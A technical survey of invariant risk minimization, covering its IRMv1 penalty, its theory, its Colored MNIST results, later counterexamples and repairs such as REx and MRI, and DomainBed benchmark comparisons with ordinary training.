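minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)
subject to: w ∈ argmin over w′ of R_e(w′ ∘ Φ), for every training environment e

This objective has two levels, because each constraint is itself a minimization problem. Every change to Φ during training would require solving again for the best classifier in each environment, which is impractical for a neural network.

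### From the constraints to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraints with a penalty that grows as w gets further from being optimal in each environment. For a linear classifier and squared error, the obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and the environment's own best classifier. It works badly. Take the features (X1, cX2), where c controls how much of the device reading the representation keeps, and the classifier (1, 0), which uses exposure alone. In hospital A the best classifier is (1/2, 1/(2c)), since it scales the reading back up to undo the factor c. The squared distance is

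1/4 + 1/(4c²)

The distance is 0.5 at c = 1, about 25 at c = 0.1 and about 2,500 at c = 0.01. At c = 0 the reading disappears and the distance drops to zero. The penalty is therefore largest right next to the representation it should favour, and training in small steps would move away from that representation. "Invariant Risk Minimization" reports the same jump in its own example, where regularizing the regression did not remove it.

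The jump arises because the formula for the best classifier contains a matrix inversion. They avoid it by measuring how far w violates the equations that the best classifier satisfies:

‖E_e[ΦΦᵀ]w − E_e[ΦY]‖²

In the example this equals c² in both hospitals, a smooth curve with its minimum at the right place.

The new penalty can be made smaller without changing any predictions. Shrinking the representation by a factor of 1,000 and enlarging the classifier by the same factor makes the penalty a million times smaller. Holding the classifier fixed prevents this without limiting which predictors can be learned, because the representation can include any transformation the classifier would have applied.

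For linear models, the fixed classifier can even be the number 1. Let v be the vector of weights that a predictor puts on the inputs. They prove that v consists of some representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment exactly when

v · ∇R_e(v) = 0 for every e

The left side is the rate at which the risk changes if one multiplies all the predictions by a number slightly above 1. A linear rule thus passes when no environment could reduce its error by scaling all of the rule's predictions up or down. To check this, one can treat the whole predictor as Φ, multiply its output by a dummy classifier w = 1, and differentiate with respect to w. The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

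minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

For squared error the derivative is 2(E_e[Φ²] − E_e[ΦY]), which is twice the violation in the earlier penalty. The derivative can be used with any convex loss, and neural network software can compute it automatically. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is ordinary training, and a larger λ gives invariance more weight. Squaring a noisy estimate of the derivative gives too large a value on average, so "Invariant Risk Minimization" estimates the derivative on two separate batches of data and multiplies the two estimates.

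### The penalty in the two hospitals

For the rule X1, E[Φ²] and E[ΦY] both equal the variance of exposure, because severity is exposure plus independent noise. The derivative is therefore zero in both hospitals. The rule (X1 + X2)/2 equals X1 + (N_Y + N_2)/2. It is the best rule for A, where E[Φ²] and E[ΦY] are both 1.5 and the penalty is zero. In B, E[Φ²] is 5.25 and E[ΦY] is 4.5, so the derivative is 1.5 and the penalty is 2.25. B's noisy device makes the rule's predictions too extreme, and multiplying them by 0.86 would reduce the error there.

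| Rule | Error in A plus error in B | Penalty in A | Penalty in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (X1 + X2)/2, best in A | 1.75 | 0 | 2.25 |
| (4X1 + X2)/5, best in B | 1.48 | 0.06 | 0 |
| (5X1 + 2X2)/7, ERM | 1.43 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Always 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

When λ = 1, the ERM rule still beats X1 (about 1.55 versus 2). X1 becomes the best of these five rules only when λ exceeds about 9. Among all linear rules, the best one gives the reading a small weight for any finite λ, about 0.01 when λ is 100.

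Each hospital's condition is a quadratic equation in the two weights, and its solutions form an ellipse. The ellipses for A and B meet at only two points, the rule X1 and the rule that always predicts zero. Two hospitals are therefore enough here, because X1 has the lower error of the two. But at X1/2, halfway between them, the penalties add up to 4.25, so under a large λ a training run that starts near zero may stay there. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the objective is not convex and that the result depends on the starting point. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) plots the objective for a problem with two binary inputs and shows that it often rises along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one.

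### The theorem for linear models

A rule that is invariant in the training environments is useful only if it stays invariant elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does in the following setting:

Y = γ · Z1 + ε
X = S(Z1, Z2)

The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z1. The learner sees only X, a linear mixture of Z1 and Z2 from which some linear map can recover Z1. Z2 may be correlated with Z1 and with ε in any way and may change between environments. It could be an effect of Y, like the device reading. Suppose that X has d dimensions and that Φ is a linear representation that keeps r of them (a matrix of rank r). If there are more than

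d − r + d/r

training environments and they are sufficiently diverse, then Φ elicits an invariant predictor in the training environments exactly when it does so in all environments.

The diversity condition, "linear general position", rules out wrong predictors that would be invariant only by coincidence. Any wrong set of weights has, in each environment, a vector by which it violates the equations for the best predictor. The condition requires these vectors to span more than d − r dimensions. An invariant representation must map all of them to zero, but a matrix of rank r can map at most d − r independent directions to zero, so a wrong predictor cannot be invariant.

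Unlike the corresponding result for invariant causal prediction, the theorem assumes no Gaussian data, causal graph or particular kind of intervention, and it allows inputs that mix the variables of interest. With 20 inputs, however, it requires at least 13 environments for a representation that keeps ten dimensions and 40 for one that keeps a single dimension. This requirement is often stricter than necessary. In the hospital example, it calls for four environments for a one-dimensional representation, although A and B are enough.

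A second theorem shows that almost every choice of covariance matrices satisfies the diversity condition, but real environments may fail it because they differ in only one or two respects. Hospitals that differ only in exposure never satisfy the condition, no matter how many there are, because (X1 + X2)/2 is the best rule in all of them. IRM would choose that rule and fail at hospital C.

### What remained unproved

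Invariance is most closely linked to causation when the environments include every permitted intervention. An intervention is permitted if it leaves E[Y | causes of Y] unchanged, keeps the graph free of cycles and keeps the variance of Y given its causes within a finite range. Arjovsky and colleagues state that, across all these environments, a predictor is invariant if and only if it uses only the direct causes of Y, and if and only if it has the smallest worst-case risk. A learner has only a few environments, so it needs a result like the linear theorem to extend invariance from those to all the others.

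They had no such result for neural networks. They hoped that each environment would remove one degree of freedom from the possible representations, as it does in the linear case, but "were unable to phrase" a suitable diversity condition and prove that it usually holds. They left this to future work.

Fixing w to a number causes another gap when Φ is nonlinear. A representation that outputs zero for every input has no penalty, because rescaling zero changes nothing, even if the average outcome is 5 and always predicting 5 would be better in every environment. The error term should rule out that case. *Invariant Risk Minimization* raised the question of whether other non-invariant predictors could have both low error and a low penalty, and in 2021 Kamath, Tangella and colleagues proved in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that some can.

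The model must also be flexible enough to represent the invariant relation. If Y is X² and X is centred on zero with a different variance in each environment, the only invariant linear rule is to predict zero, even though X is the sole cause of Y. When a model is too simple for the task, "Invariant Risk Minimization" recommends lowering λ and falling back on ordinary training.

Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, defended in December 2019, contains a longer version of the paper with additional results on nonlinear predictors and the number of environments. Arjovsky (2019) writes that generalizing to a different distribution is impossible without assumptions, and that useful assumptions must be roughly true of real problems and strong enough for an algorithm to exploit. He surveys robotics, computer vision, language and fairness, but notes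 that the chapter doesn't apply the theory to those fields.

### Tests on synthetic data

The paper's first experiment enlarges the three-variable example. X1 and X2 have ten dimensions each, and the environments are labelled by a number e that sets the size of the noise. Arjovsky and colleagues trained on 1,000 samples from environments with e = 0.2, 2 and 5. They varied three features of the problem, which gives eight versions:

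- the learner sees X1 and X2 themselves, or a rotated mixture of them;
- there is no hidden common cause, or a ten-dimensional one affects X1, Y and X2;
- the noise that changes between environments is that of Y, or that of X2.

Arjovsky et al. measured the error in the estimated weights on the causes and the size of the weights on the effects, which should be zero. IRM was the most accurate on both measures in all eight versions of the experiment, and in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ERM. Invariant causal prediction seldom accepted a variable as a cause, so it gave the effects little weight, but its estimated weights on the causes were far off.

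The comparison with invariant causal prediction is of limited value because that method assumes unmixed inputs, no hidden common causes and constant noise in Y, and only one of the eight versions of the experiment meets all three assumptions. IRM's advantage over ERM is more impressive, particularly when there is a hidden common cause, which violates IRM's own assumptions. The experiment also uses only three environments, fewer than the theorem requires unless the representation keeps at least 19 of the 20 dimensions.

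"Invariant Risk Minimization" chose λ by cross-validation on the environment with e = 5, which was one of the training environments, so the choice used no data from outside them.

### Colored MNIST

The second experiment tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a task Arjovsky and colleagues built from the standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as class 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25, so the shape of the digit predicts the final label correctly 75% of the time. They coloured each image red if its final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colour with probability p. In the two training environments p was 0.2 and 0.1, and in the test environment it was 0.9.

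Colour therefore predicts the label correctly for 80% and 90% of the images in the two training environments, but for only 10% in the test environment. Each training environment has 25,000 images and the test environment has 10,000, according to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021). Each image is 14 by 14 pixels with two colour channels, and the model is a small fully connected network.

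The design depends on the label noise. Without it, the digit's shape would determine the label, and a network could reach zero training error by ignoring colour. In the dialogue between two students that closes the paper, one remarks that ordinary training is especially useful when a perfect predictor exists. With the noise, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, and only the difference between 80% and 90% shows that colour is unstable.

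The mean accuracy over ten runs, with its standard deviation, was as follows.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

A model that relied on colour alone would be right 85% of the time in training and 10% at test, and no rule can do better than 85% on new images from the training environments. ERM's 87.4% in training suggests that the network also memorized some training images. Kamath and colleagues reduce the task to two binary inputs, digit class and colour, to show what each method should learn. With labels of −1 and 1, the best pooled rule predicts 0.89 in the direction both inputs indicate when they agree. When they disagree, it predicts 0.31 in the direction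 of the colour, so the predicted label always follows the colour. The invariant rule predicts 0.5 in the direction indicated by the digit and ignores the colour.

IRM's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was about 50 points higher. IRM's test accuracy was about six points below that of the grayscale model, which cannot use colour. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output. The curves for the three environments were closer together for IRM than for ERM. The IRM curves still differed at extreme outputs, which the researchers attributed to the small number of images there.

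The result shows that the penalty can make a neural network abandon a strong but unstable clue, though other kinds of methods might do the same. "Invariant Risk Minimization" acknowledges that matching the distribution of features within each class would in principle solve the task as well, because the digits and the labels have the same distribution in every environment. Feature matching would fail if the mix of digits also changed between environments, but the paper does not test this.

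### Choosing the penalty weight

The 66.9% result used a λ of about 91,257. *Fishr* (2021), which reuses the original set-up, reports that this value came from a random search over 50 trials. The same search set the network width at 390 units, the learning rate at about 0.0005 and the warm-up period at 190 of the 501 training iterations. According to *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction on GitHub, the original code leaves out the penalty during the warm-up and then applies it at full value. The warm-up may help the network avoid the useless solution near zero that a heavy penalty creates.

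Kamath and colleagues report that Arjovsky's team searched for the IRM network with the highest minimum accuracy across the two training environments and the test environment, but picked the settings for ERM arbitrarily. The comparison therefore favoured IRM, and the 66.9% is what the method can achieve when tuned using test data, which a practitioner with only the training environments could not do.

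To remove this advantage, Kamath's team trained both methods 100 times with random settings from the same ranges, using squared error. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM, though not quite the lowest possible, so the original finding does not depend entirely on the selection. But when they picked the network that best met the IRMv1 objective on the training environments, with λ at a million, its test loss was notably higher than from always predicting zero. They knew of no principled way to choose λ.

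Ordinary validation, which picks the λ with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, will choose a value too small to have any effect. This is because a network that follows colour is right on 85% of those images, and one that follows shape on 75%. A suggestion in the GitHub reproduction is to keep a whole environment aside for validation, but that would require at least four environments, and Colored MNIST has three.

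Later work on the task has mostly kept the original practice. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) used the same strategy of 50 random trials for its own method. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls selecting settings on data from the test environment standard for Colored MNIST. It follows this practice too, describing it as "not ideal" but quite difficult to avoid.

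## Counterexamples and repairs to invariant risk minimization, since 2020

From 2020 on, several groups constructed cases in which IRM fails even with unlimited data, perfect optimization and a well-chosen λ. Some of these cases are evidence against the principle that a single classifier should be the best one in every environment, while others are evidence only against IRMv1, the penalty used to approximate that principle.

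### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse classification with labels y = 1 and y = −1 and two groups of Gaussian features that depend on the label. The invariant features have mean yμ_c in every environment. The k environmental features, such as the background of a photograph, have mean yμ_e, where μ_e differs between environments. The learner's input is a mixture of the two groups. If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when there are more than k environments.

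A small example shows where this number comes from. Let y = 1 stand for a cow and y = −1 for a camel, and let the background have two features, greenness and brightness, each with variance 1. For cows, their means are (2, 1) in one country and (1, 2) in another, and the means for camels are the negatives of these. If cows and camels are equally common, the best weight on a Gaussian feature with means m and −m and variance s is 2m/s. The best weight on greenness alone is therefore 4 in the first country and 2 in the second, which violates the constraint. The sum of greenness and brightness has mean 3 for cows and variance 2 in both countries, so its best weight is 3 in both, and it satisfies the constraint even though it uses only the background.

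Suppose the animal's shape is an invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1. A rule that uses shape alone misclassifies 16% of the animals, and a rule that adds the background sum misclassifies about 1%. Both rules satisfy the constraint, so IRM chooses the second because its error is lower. In a country where the background means for cows are (−2, −1), that rule is wrong 93% of the time.

When the variances are equal, a combination of background features passes if its mean is the same in every environment, which means its weights are perpendicular to every difference between the environments' means. E environments have at most E − 1 independent differences, so in k dimensions a perpendicular direction always remains if E is k or less. With k + 1 environments in general position, the differences span the whole space and every combination of background features fails. A third country with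 means (2, 2) would rule out the sum, whose best weight there is 4, but one with means (1.5, 1.5) would not, because those means lie on the line between those of the first two countries.

For three invariant and six environmental features, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that ten environments are sufficient, while Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that seven are both sufficient and necessary. Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated this case with invariant features that allowed 71.9% accuracy and environmental features that allowed 99.8%. With up to six environments, IRM mostly matched ERM, and both failed badly when the environmental means changed sign. With more than six, IRM came close to the best invariant predictor, but training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

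This criticism applies to the principle itself, because even a better penalty cannot exclude a rule that satisfies the constraint exactly. It is most serious for photographs, where k could be in the thousands. The count is too pessimistic if all environments, including future ones, differ in only a few directions, because relying on a background combination that never changes does no harm.

### Nonlinear mixtures

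Arjovsky and colleagues had hoped that, for neural networks too, each new environment would remove one degree of freedom. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this intuition is wrong, and construct a predictor as a counterexample. They place a ball around each environment's mean and another around its mirror image for the other label, making the balls large enough to hold nearly all the training examples. Their representation returns only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the classifier uses the weights that ERM would choose.

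With 100 environmental features of variance 1 and balls of radius 14, fewer than four training examples in a million fall outside the balls. A training set of ordinary size would probably contain no such examples, and the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero. In an environment whose mean is far from the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental correlations have also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

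More environments help here only if they cover the range of possible environments, in which case ERM would do about as well. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the penalized objective, but not that training would produce it. For that, the network would have to learn a boundary around each cluster of examples. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction also relies on environments that barely overlap.

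### A rule that IRMv1 wrongly accepts

Kamath and colleagues found a failure in the penalty itself, in the two-input version of Colored MNIST. The digit class x1, the colour x2 and the label Y are all −1 or 1. Let *a* be the average of x1·Y, which is 1 minus twice the share of images whose digit disagrees with the label, and let *b* be the same quantity for colour. Only *b* changes between environments. For a rule w1·x1 + w2·x2, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

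w1² + w2² + 2·w1·w2·a·b = w1·a + w2·b

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another leaves 2·w1·w2·a = w2. One way to satisfy it is w2 = 0, which gives the invariant rule w1 = a or the rule that always predicts zero. The other, which the French researcher Léon Bottou worked out for them, is

w1 = 1/(2a), w2 = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²))

These extra solutions use colour. They exist only if a² is greater than 1/2, meaning the digit disagrees with the label in fewer than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of images.

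Suppose the digit disagrees with the label in 10% of images, so a = 0.8. Colour disagrees with the label in 20% of images in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% at test. The table gives half the mean squared error of each rule.

| Rule | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
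| IRMv1 with unlimited λ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The IRMv1 rule relies on colour more than ERM does and has a higher test error. It satisfies the IRMv1 penalty because the penalty checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would help. In the first training environment, the average label is 0.95 when digit and colour both indicate 1, and 0.38 when the digit indicates 1 and the colour −1. The rule predicts 0.96 and 0.29. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, so no single multiplier corrects both. Exact IRM compares the average label for each output separately, so it rejects the rule.

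Adding training environments does not help as long as colour disagrees with the label in fewer than 28% of images in each. Raising λ makes the problem worse, because the weight on colour grows steadily from its value under ERM. In the original Colored MNIST, the task that made IRM known, the digit disagrees with the label in 25% of images. This makes a² only 0.25, so the extra solutions don't exist and the penalty works there. With logistic loss, the failure begins at a lower level of label noise, about 7.7%.

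The damage is limited because all three trained rules follow the digit whenever digit and colour disagree. Each is right on 90% of images in every environment, and they differ only in confidence. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits with these percentages. IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM, and the two had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour separately.

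### Invariant predictors that are not the best choice

Exact IRM can also choose badly among rules that are truly invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two inputs take the values −1, 0 and 1, and in every environment the average label is 0.3 times the value of either input taken alone. The first input is 0 in a third of cases everywhere. The second is 0 less often in the training environments, so it predicts the label better there and IRM selects it. In other environments the second input is almost always 0, so it carries almost no information about the label, even though the relation between them is unchanged. The rule based on it then has a loss of 0.50, the same as always predicting zero, while the rule based on the first input keeps its loss of 0.47.

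In 2020, Masanori Koyama and Shoichiro Yamaguchi studied when an invariant predictor performs best in the worst case. They extended the argument of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues from subsets of the inputs to learned features. Roughly, the possible environments must include some where the other inputs add no information, such as the hospital whose device shows random numbers. Otherwise, a rule that gives those inputs some weight may do better.

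### When the invariant features settle the label

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, examine classification tasks in which the invariant features contain everything the input reveals about the label. They think most data sets labelled by people are like this, because annotators look at the object and ignore the background. Exceptions include blurred photographs, where an annotator may use the background to guess.

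In their simplest example, the animal's shape is 0 or 1 and equals the label, and the background agrees with the shape more than half the time. Consider the rule that answers "cow" if

w1·shape + w2·background > (w1 + w2)/2

Every such rule with w1 greater than the absolute value of w2 makes no mistakes in any training environment. It is therefore optimal in each and satisfies the constraint, so even infinitely many training environments would not distinguish the rule with weights (2, 1) from the rule with weights (1, 0). Their predictions differ only when the background takes a new value. With weights (2, 1), a cow against a background of −1 scores 1, below the threshold of 1.5, and is misclassified as a camel.

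This problem does not arise in Colored MNIST, because label noise means the colour carries information about the label that the digit lacks. An earlier study found that IRM does no better than ERM in a version where the digit determines the label. The problem does not arise in linear regression either, because the predicted value must be right, while a classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary.

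Ahuja and colleagues repair this by adding an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation keeps. Among the rules that have low error and satisfy IRM's constraint, their method selects the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how varied the output is. If the background agrees with the shape 90% of the time, the score of rule (2, 1) takes four values and has an entropy of about 1.47 bits. The score of rule (1, 0) takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit, so the method selects (1, 0), which ignores the background.

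The guarantee requires that the invariant features in new environments stay within the range seen in training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that without this condition, no algorithm can be sure of success in linear classification. If the training data leave a gap between cows and camels, many boundaries fit the data equally well, and the data don't show how to classify an animal that falls in the gap. Ahuja and colleagues report that the combined method worked on a set of small linear test problems and on several real data sets.

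### Finite samples

All the failures described so far occur with unlimited data. With finite samples, exact invariance is almost never possible. Kamath and colleagues start from three environments in which the digit disagrees with the label in exactly 25% of images, and IRM succeeds. They then change the percentages to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, as sampling would, and make similarly small changes for colour. The only predictor that then satisfies the IRMv1 condition exactly is the one that always outputs zero. IRMv1 itself gives nearly the same results as before while λ is small, then jumps to the zero predictor as λ grows.

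The safe range of λ therefore depends on the amount of data. Kamath and colleagues suggest accepting any classifier that is within a small margin of the best in each environment, but leave open how to implement this.

### Other objectives

In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues proposed risk extrapolation (REx), which penalizes differences between the environments' errors:

average of R_e + λ · variance of R_e across environments

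REx avoids the two-input failure. In that example, a linear rule has the same error in both training environments only if w2 = 0 or w1 = 1/a, and the invariant rule has the lowest error among these. REx also finds X1 in hospitals A and B, where X1 is the only linear rule with equal errors. Krueger and colleagues reported that REx outperformed IRM when the input distribution shifted together with the spurious correlations.

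REx requires more to stay constant across environments than IRM does. If the noise in severity has variance 1 in hospital A and 2 in B, X1 has errors of 1 and 2. The rule (3X1 + X2)/4 has errors of 0.625 and 1.375, which are lower and closer together. The REx objective is therefore lower for this rule than for X1 at every λ, although the rule's error at hospital C would be about 6.8. IRM's penalty for X1 is still zero. Like IRM, REx also fails when there are too few environments. The background sum in the two-country example has the same error in both countries, so REx doesn't penalize it. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this failure occurs for any λ, and show that REx also fails on their nonlinear construction.

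*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) replaces the penalty with a game. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model predicts with their average. The environments take turns adjusting their classifiers to lower their own errors. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where no environment can lower its error by changing only its own classifier. Because each environment can move the average to any classifier, the average at an equilibrium must be the best classifier for every environment, which is IRM's constraint. The method does not need linear classifiers, so it avoids the gap that Kamath and colleagues found. In its developers' experiments it was as accurate as IRMv1 or more so, and its results varied less between runs. But because its equilibria are IRM's invariant predictors, it still fails where the IRM principle fails.

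IRM keeps the average label for a given output constant across environments. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reverses this with a method called MRI, which keeps the average output for a given label constant. The table gives the test loss on four tasks. The first two versions of IRMv1 and MRI differ in how they enforce the constraint. One uses a plain penalty, and the other uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty's weight during training.

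| Method | Regression | Classification | Colored MNIST, version a | Colored MNIST, version b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.37 | 1.16 | 1.44 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, plain penalty | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| MRI, plain penalty | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| MRI, augmented Lagrangian | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Reference model without the spurious feature | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

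IRMv1 with a plain penalty had a training loss of 0.69, which is what a classifier gets by giving both classes a probability of one half, so it seems to have collapsed to that useless rule on all three classification tasks. MRI came close to the reference model, but its condition suits problems in which the label produces the inputs. In the hospital example, the average device reading for a given severity equals that severity everywhere, while the average exposure for a given severity depends on how varied exposure is, so MRI would accept the device reading and reject exposure, which is the cause.

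### Limits that remain in 2025 and 2026

None of these repairs removes the need for varied, labelled environments. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) notes that IRM is the same as ordinary training when there is only one environment. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) abandons IRM for graph data because the method needs data already divided into well-defined environments. ZIN, a method from 2022, learns the division from additional information about each example. According to *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), ZIN assumes that the training environments are mixtures of a set of linearly independent ones, so it still depends on the data varying enough.

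A penalty can also cause what *DivIL* (2025) calls "over-invariance", in which a model trained on a limited set of environments discards minor features that are in fact invariant. A network might learn to recognize cows by their outline and ignore the shape of their ears, which would have helped it recognize a cow half hidden behind a fence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, still lists too few environments, uninformative representations and poor optimization among the reasons invariant training fails.

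Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, tried to apply IRM's principle to a different objective, which trains a network to give each class its own compact region of the representation. They required the same solution to be optimal in every training environment. In their example, one input always equals the label, and another, such as the background, disagrees with the label at a rate that varies between environments. A representation that uses only the second input meets the requirement, but the classifier is then wrong as often as that input is, for example 1% of the time in one training environment, 2% in another and 98% at test. Given enough data, IRM itself would reject this representation, because the average label for a given background differs between the training environments.

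## Invariance methods against ordinary training on image benchmarks, 2020–2026

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) beat ordinary training by about 50 points on Colored MNIST, but that task is artificial. On more realistic images, researchers had tested their methods with different data, networks and settings, so their results were not comparable. In July 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* described DomainBed, a software suite that runs competing methods under identical conditions. Both had co-written the IRM paper with Arjovsky and Bottou, so they had no obvious reason to favour ordinary training.

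### The DomainBed comparison

DomainBed contains seven image collections, each divided into several environments. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are artificial, and the environments in Rotated MNIST differ in how far the digits are turned. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Office-Home and DomainNet also mix picture styles, VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras in different places. Each model is trained on all but one environment in a collection and tested on the remaining one, with every environment left out in turn.

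The first version compared nine algorithms: ERM, IRM, four feature-matching methods, a method that trains on blends of images from different environments, one that simulates adapting to new environments during training, and group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which gives more weight to environments with larger errors. For each algorithm and hidden environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are values set before training, such as IRM's penalty weight λ. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Except on the digit tasks, every network started from ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet.

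With hyperparameters chosen on held-out images from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%. CORAL, a feature-matching method, scored highest at 67.2%. No method beat ERM by more than one percentage point under any of the three selection rules tested. Most of IRM's deficit came from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%.

ERM also beat the best previously published results on four of the data sets, for instance scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed this to a larger network, distorted copies of the training images, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more data. They added that the same techniques might also improve competing methods. Some of the progress reported in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparing new methods with a weak version of ERM.

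The 2021 version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, published at the ICLR conference, covers 14 algorithms and 58,000 networks. Among the added algorithms, risk extrapolation averaged 65.6% accuracy and marginal transfer learning 66.2%, compared with 66.6% for ERM, 65.4% for IRM and 67.5% for CORAL. In a new experiment, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's advantage over ERM. The claim that ERM beats published results became narrower, because another team's method had meanwhile reached 87.8% on PACS, where ERM reached 85.5%. ERM still led the published results on the other three data sets and on the average over all four.

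The conference version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper repeats the claim that no method beat ERM by more than one point, but under one selection rule CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2%. Neither this improvement nor any other was statistically significant over three repetitions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also acknowledged that a method can be shown not to beat ERM only in a particular setting, not in general. Many of the methods become ERM at some hyperparameter values, as IRM does when λ is zero, so they should not do much worse than ERM if the tuning works.

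### Choosing hyperparameters without the test environment

In ordinary machine learning, researchers choose hyperparameters by accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution as the test data. In domain generalization no such data exist, and using a substitute requires an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore considered a method incomplete without its own rule for choosing hyperparameters.

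"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" tested three rules for choosing hyperparameters. The first uses held-out images from the training environments, which makes sense if the new environment is similar to them. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and measures accuracy there, as if all environments were random draws from one population. The third uses images from the test environment. According to the paper, this is not a valid way to compare methods, so it was limited to one look at the test data for each of the 20 hyperparameter combinations. The table gives the percentages from the first version.

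| Hyperparameters chosen on | ERM, seven data sets | IRM, seven data sets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| A training environment left out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six data sets, IRM averaged about 1.7 points lower than ERM, even with access to the test environment.

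A score of 52% on Colored MNIST is the average of three very different results. Colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of images in the three environments. If the suite holds out the first or second environment, the training data include the third, where colour is reversed. Colour then predicts almost nothing in the pooled data, so ERM learns to follow the digit and is right about 75% of the time. If the suite holds out the reversed environment, ERM follows colour and is right about 10% of the time. These three results average 53.3%. IRM's 51.8% therefore means it failed on the reversed environment as badly as ERM did. Its 70.2% when test images were used to choose its settings implies at least 60% there, since a rule based on the digit can't do much better than 75% on the other two.

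On Colored MNIST, validating on held-out images from the training environments favours a network that relies on colour, and the dataset has too few environments to set one aside instead.

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, looked for a theoretical reason why ERM does well in new environments. An established theory bounds the error in a new environment by the training error plus a measure of how much the environments differ, which would justify selecting models on training images. They found that this theory does not closely explain the results of ERM networks.

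In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) solved the selection problem for Colored MNIST without test images. They trained one network to predict which environment an image came from, given its label, so the network had to learn the features whose relation to the label varies between environments, such as colour. They then paired each image with one that had similar values of these features but the other label, for instance a cow on grass with a camel on grass. In the paired data, the background no longer predicts the animal. Training and selecting hyperparameters on such pairs gave an average accuracy of 71.2% on Colored MNIST, and 69.7% in the reversed environment. The training environments therefore contained the information needed to reject colour, which the usual selection rule did not use.

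Training details affect results, as does selection. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) tested only on the reversed environment. IRM scored 52.5% from a random start and 69.7% after ERM pretraining, while ERM scored 27.9% either way.

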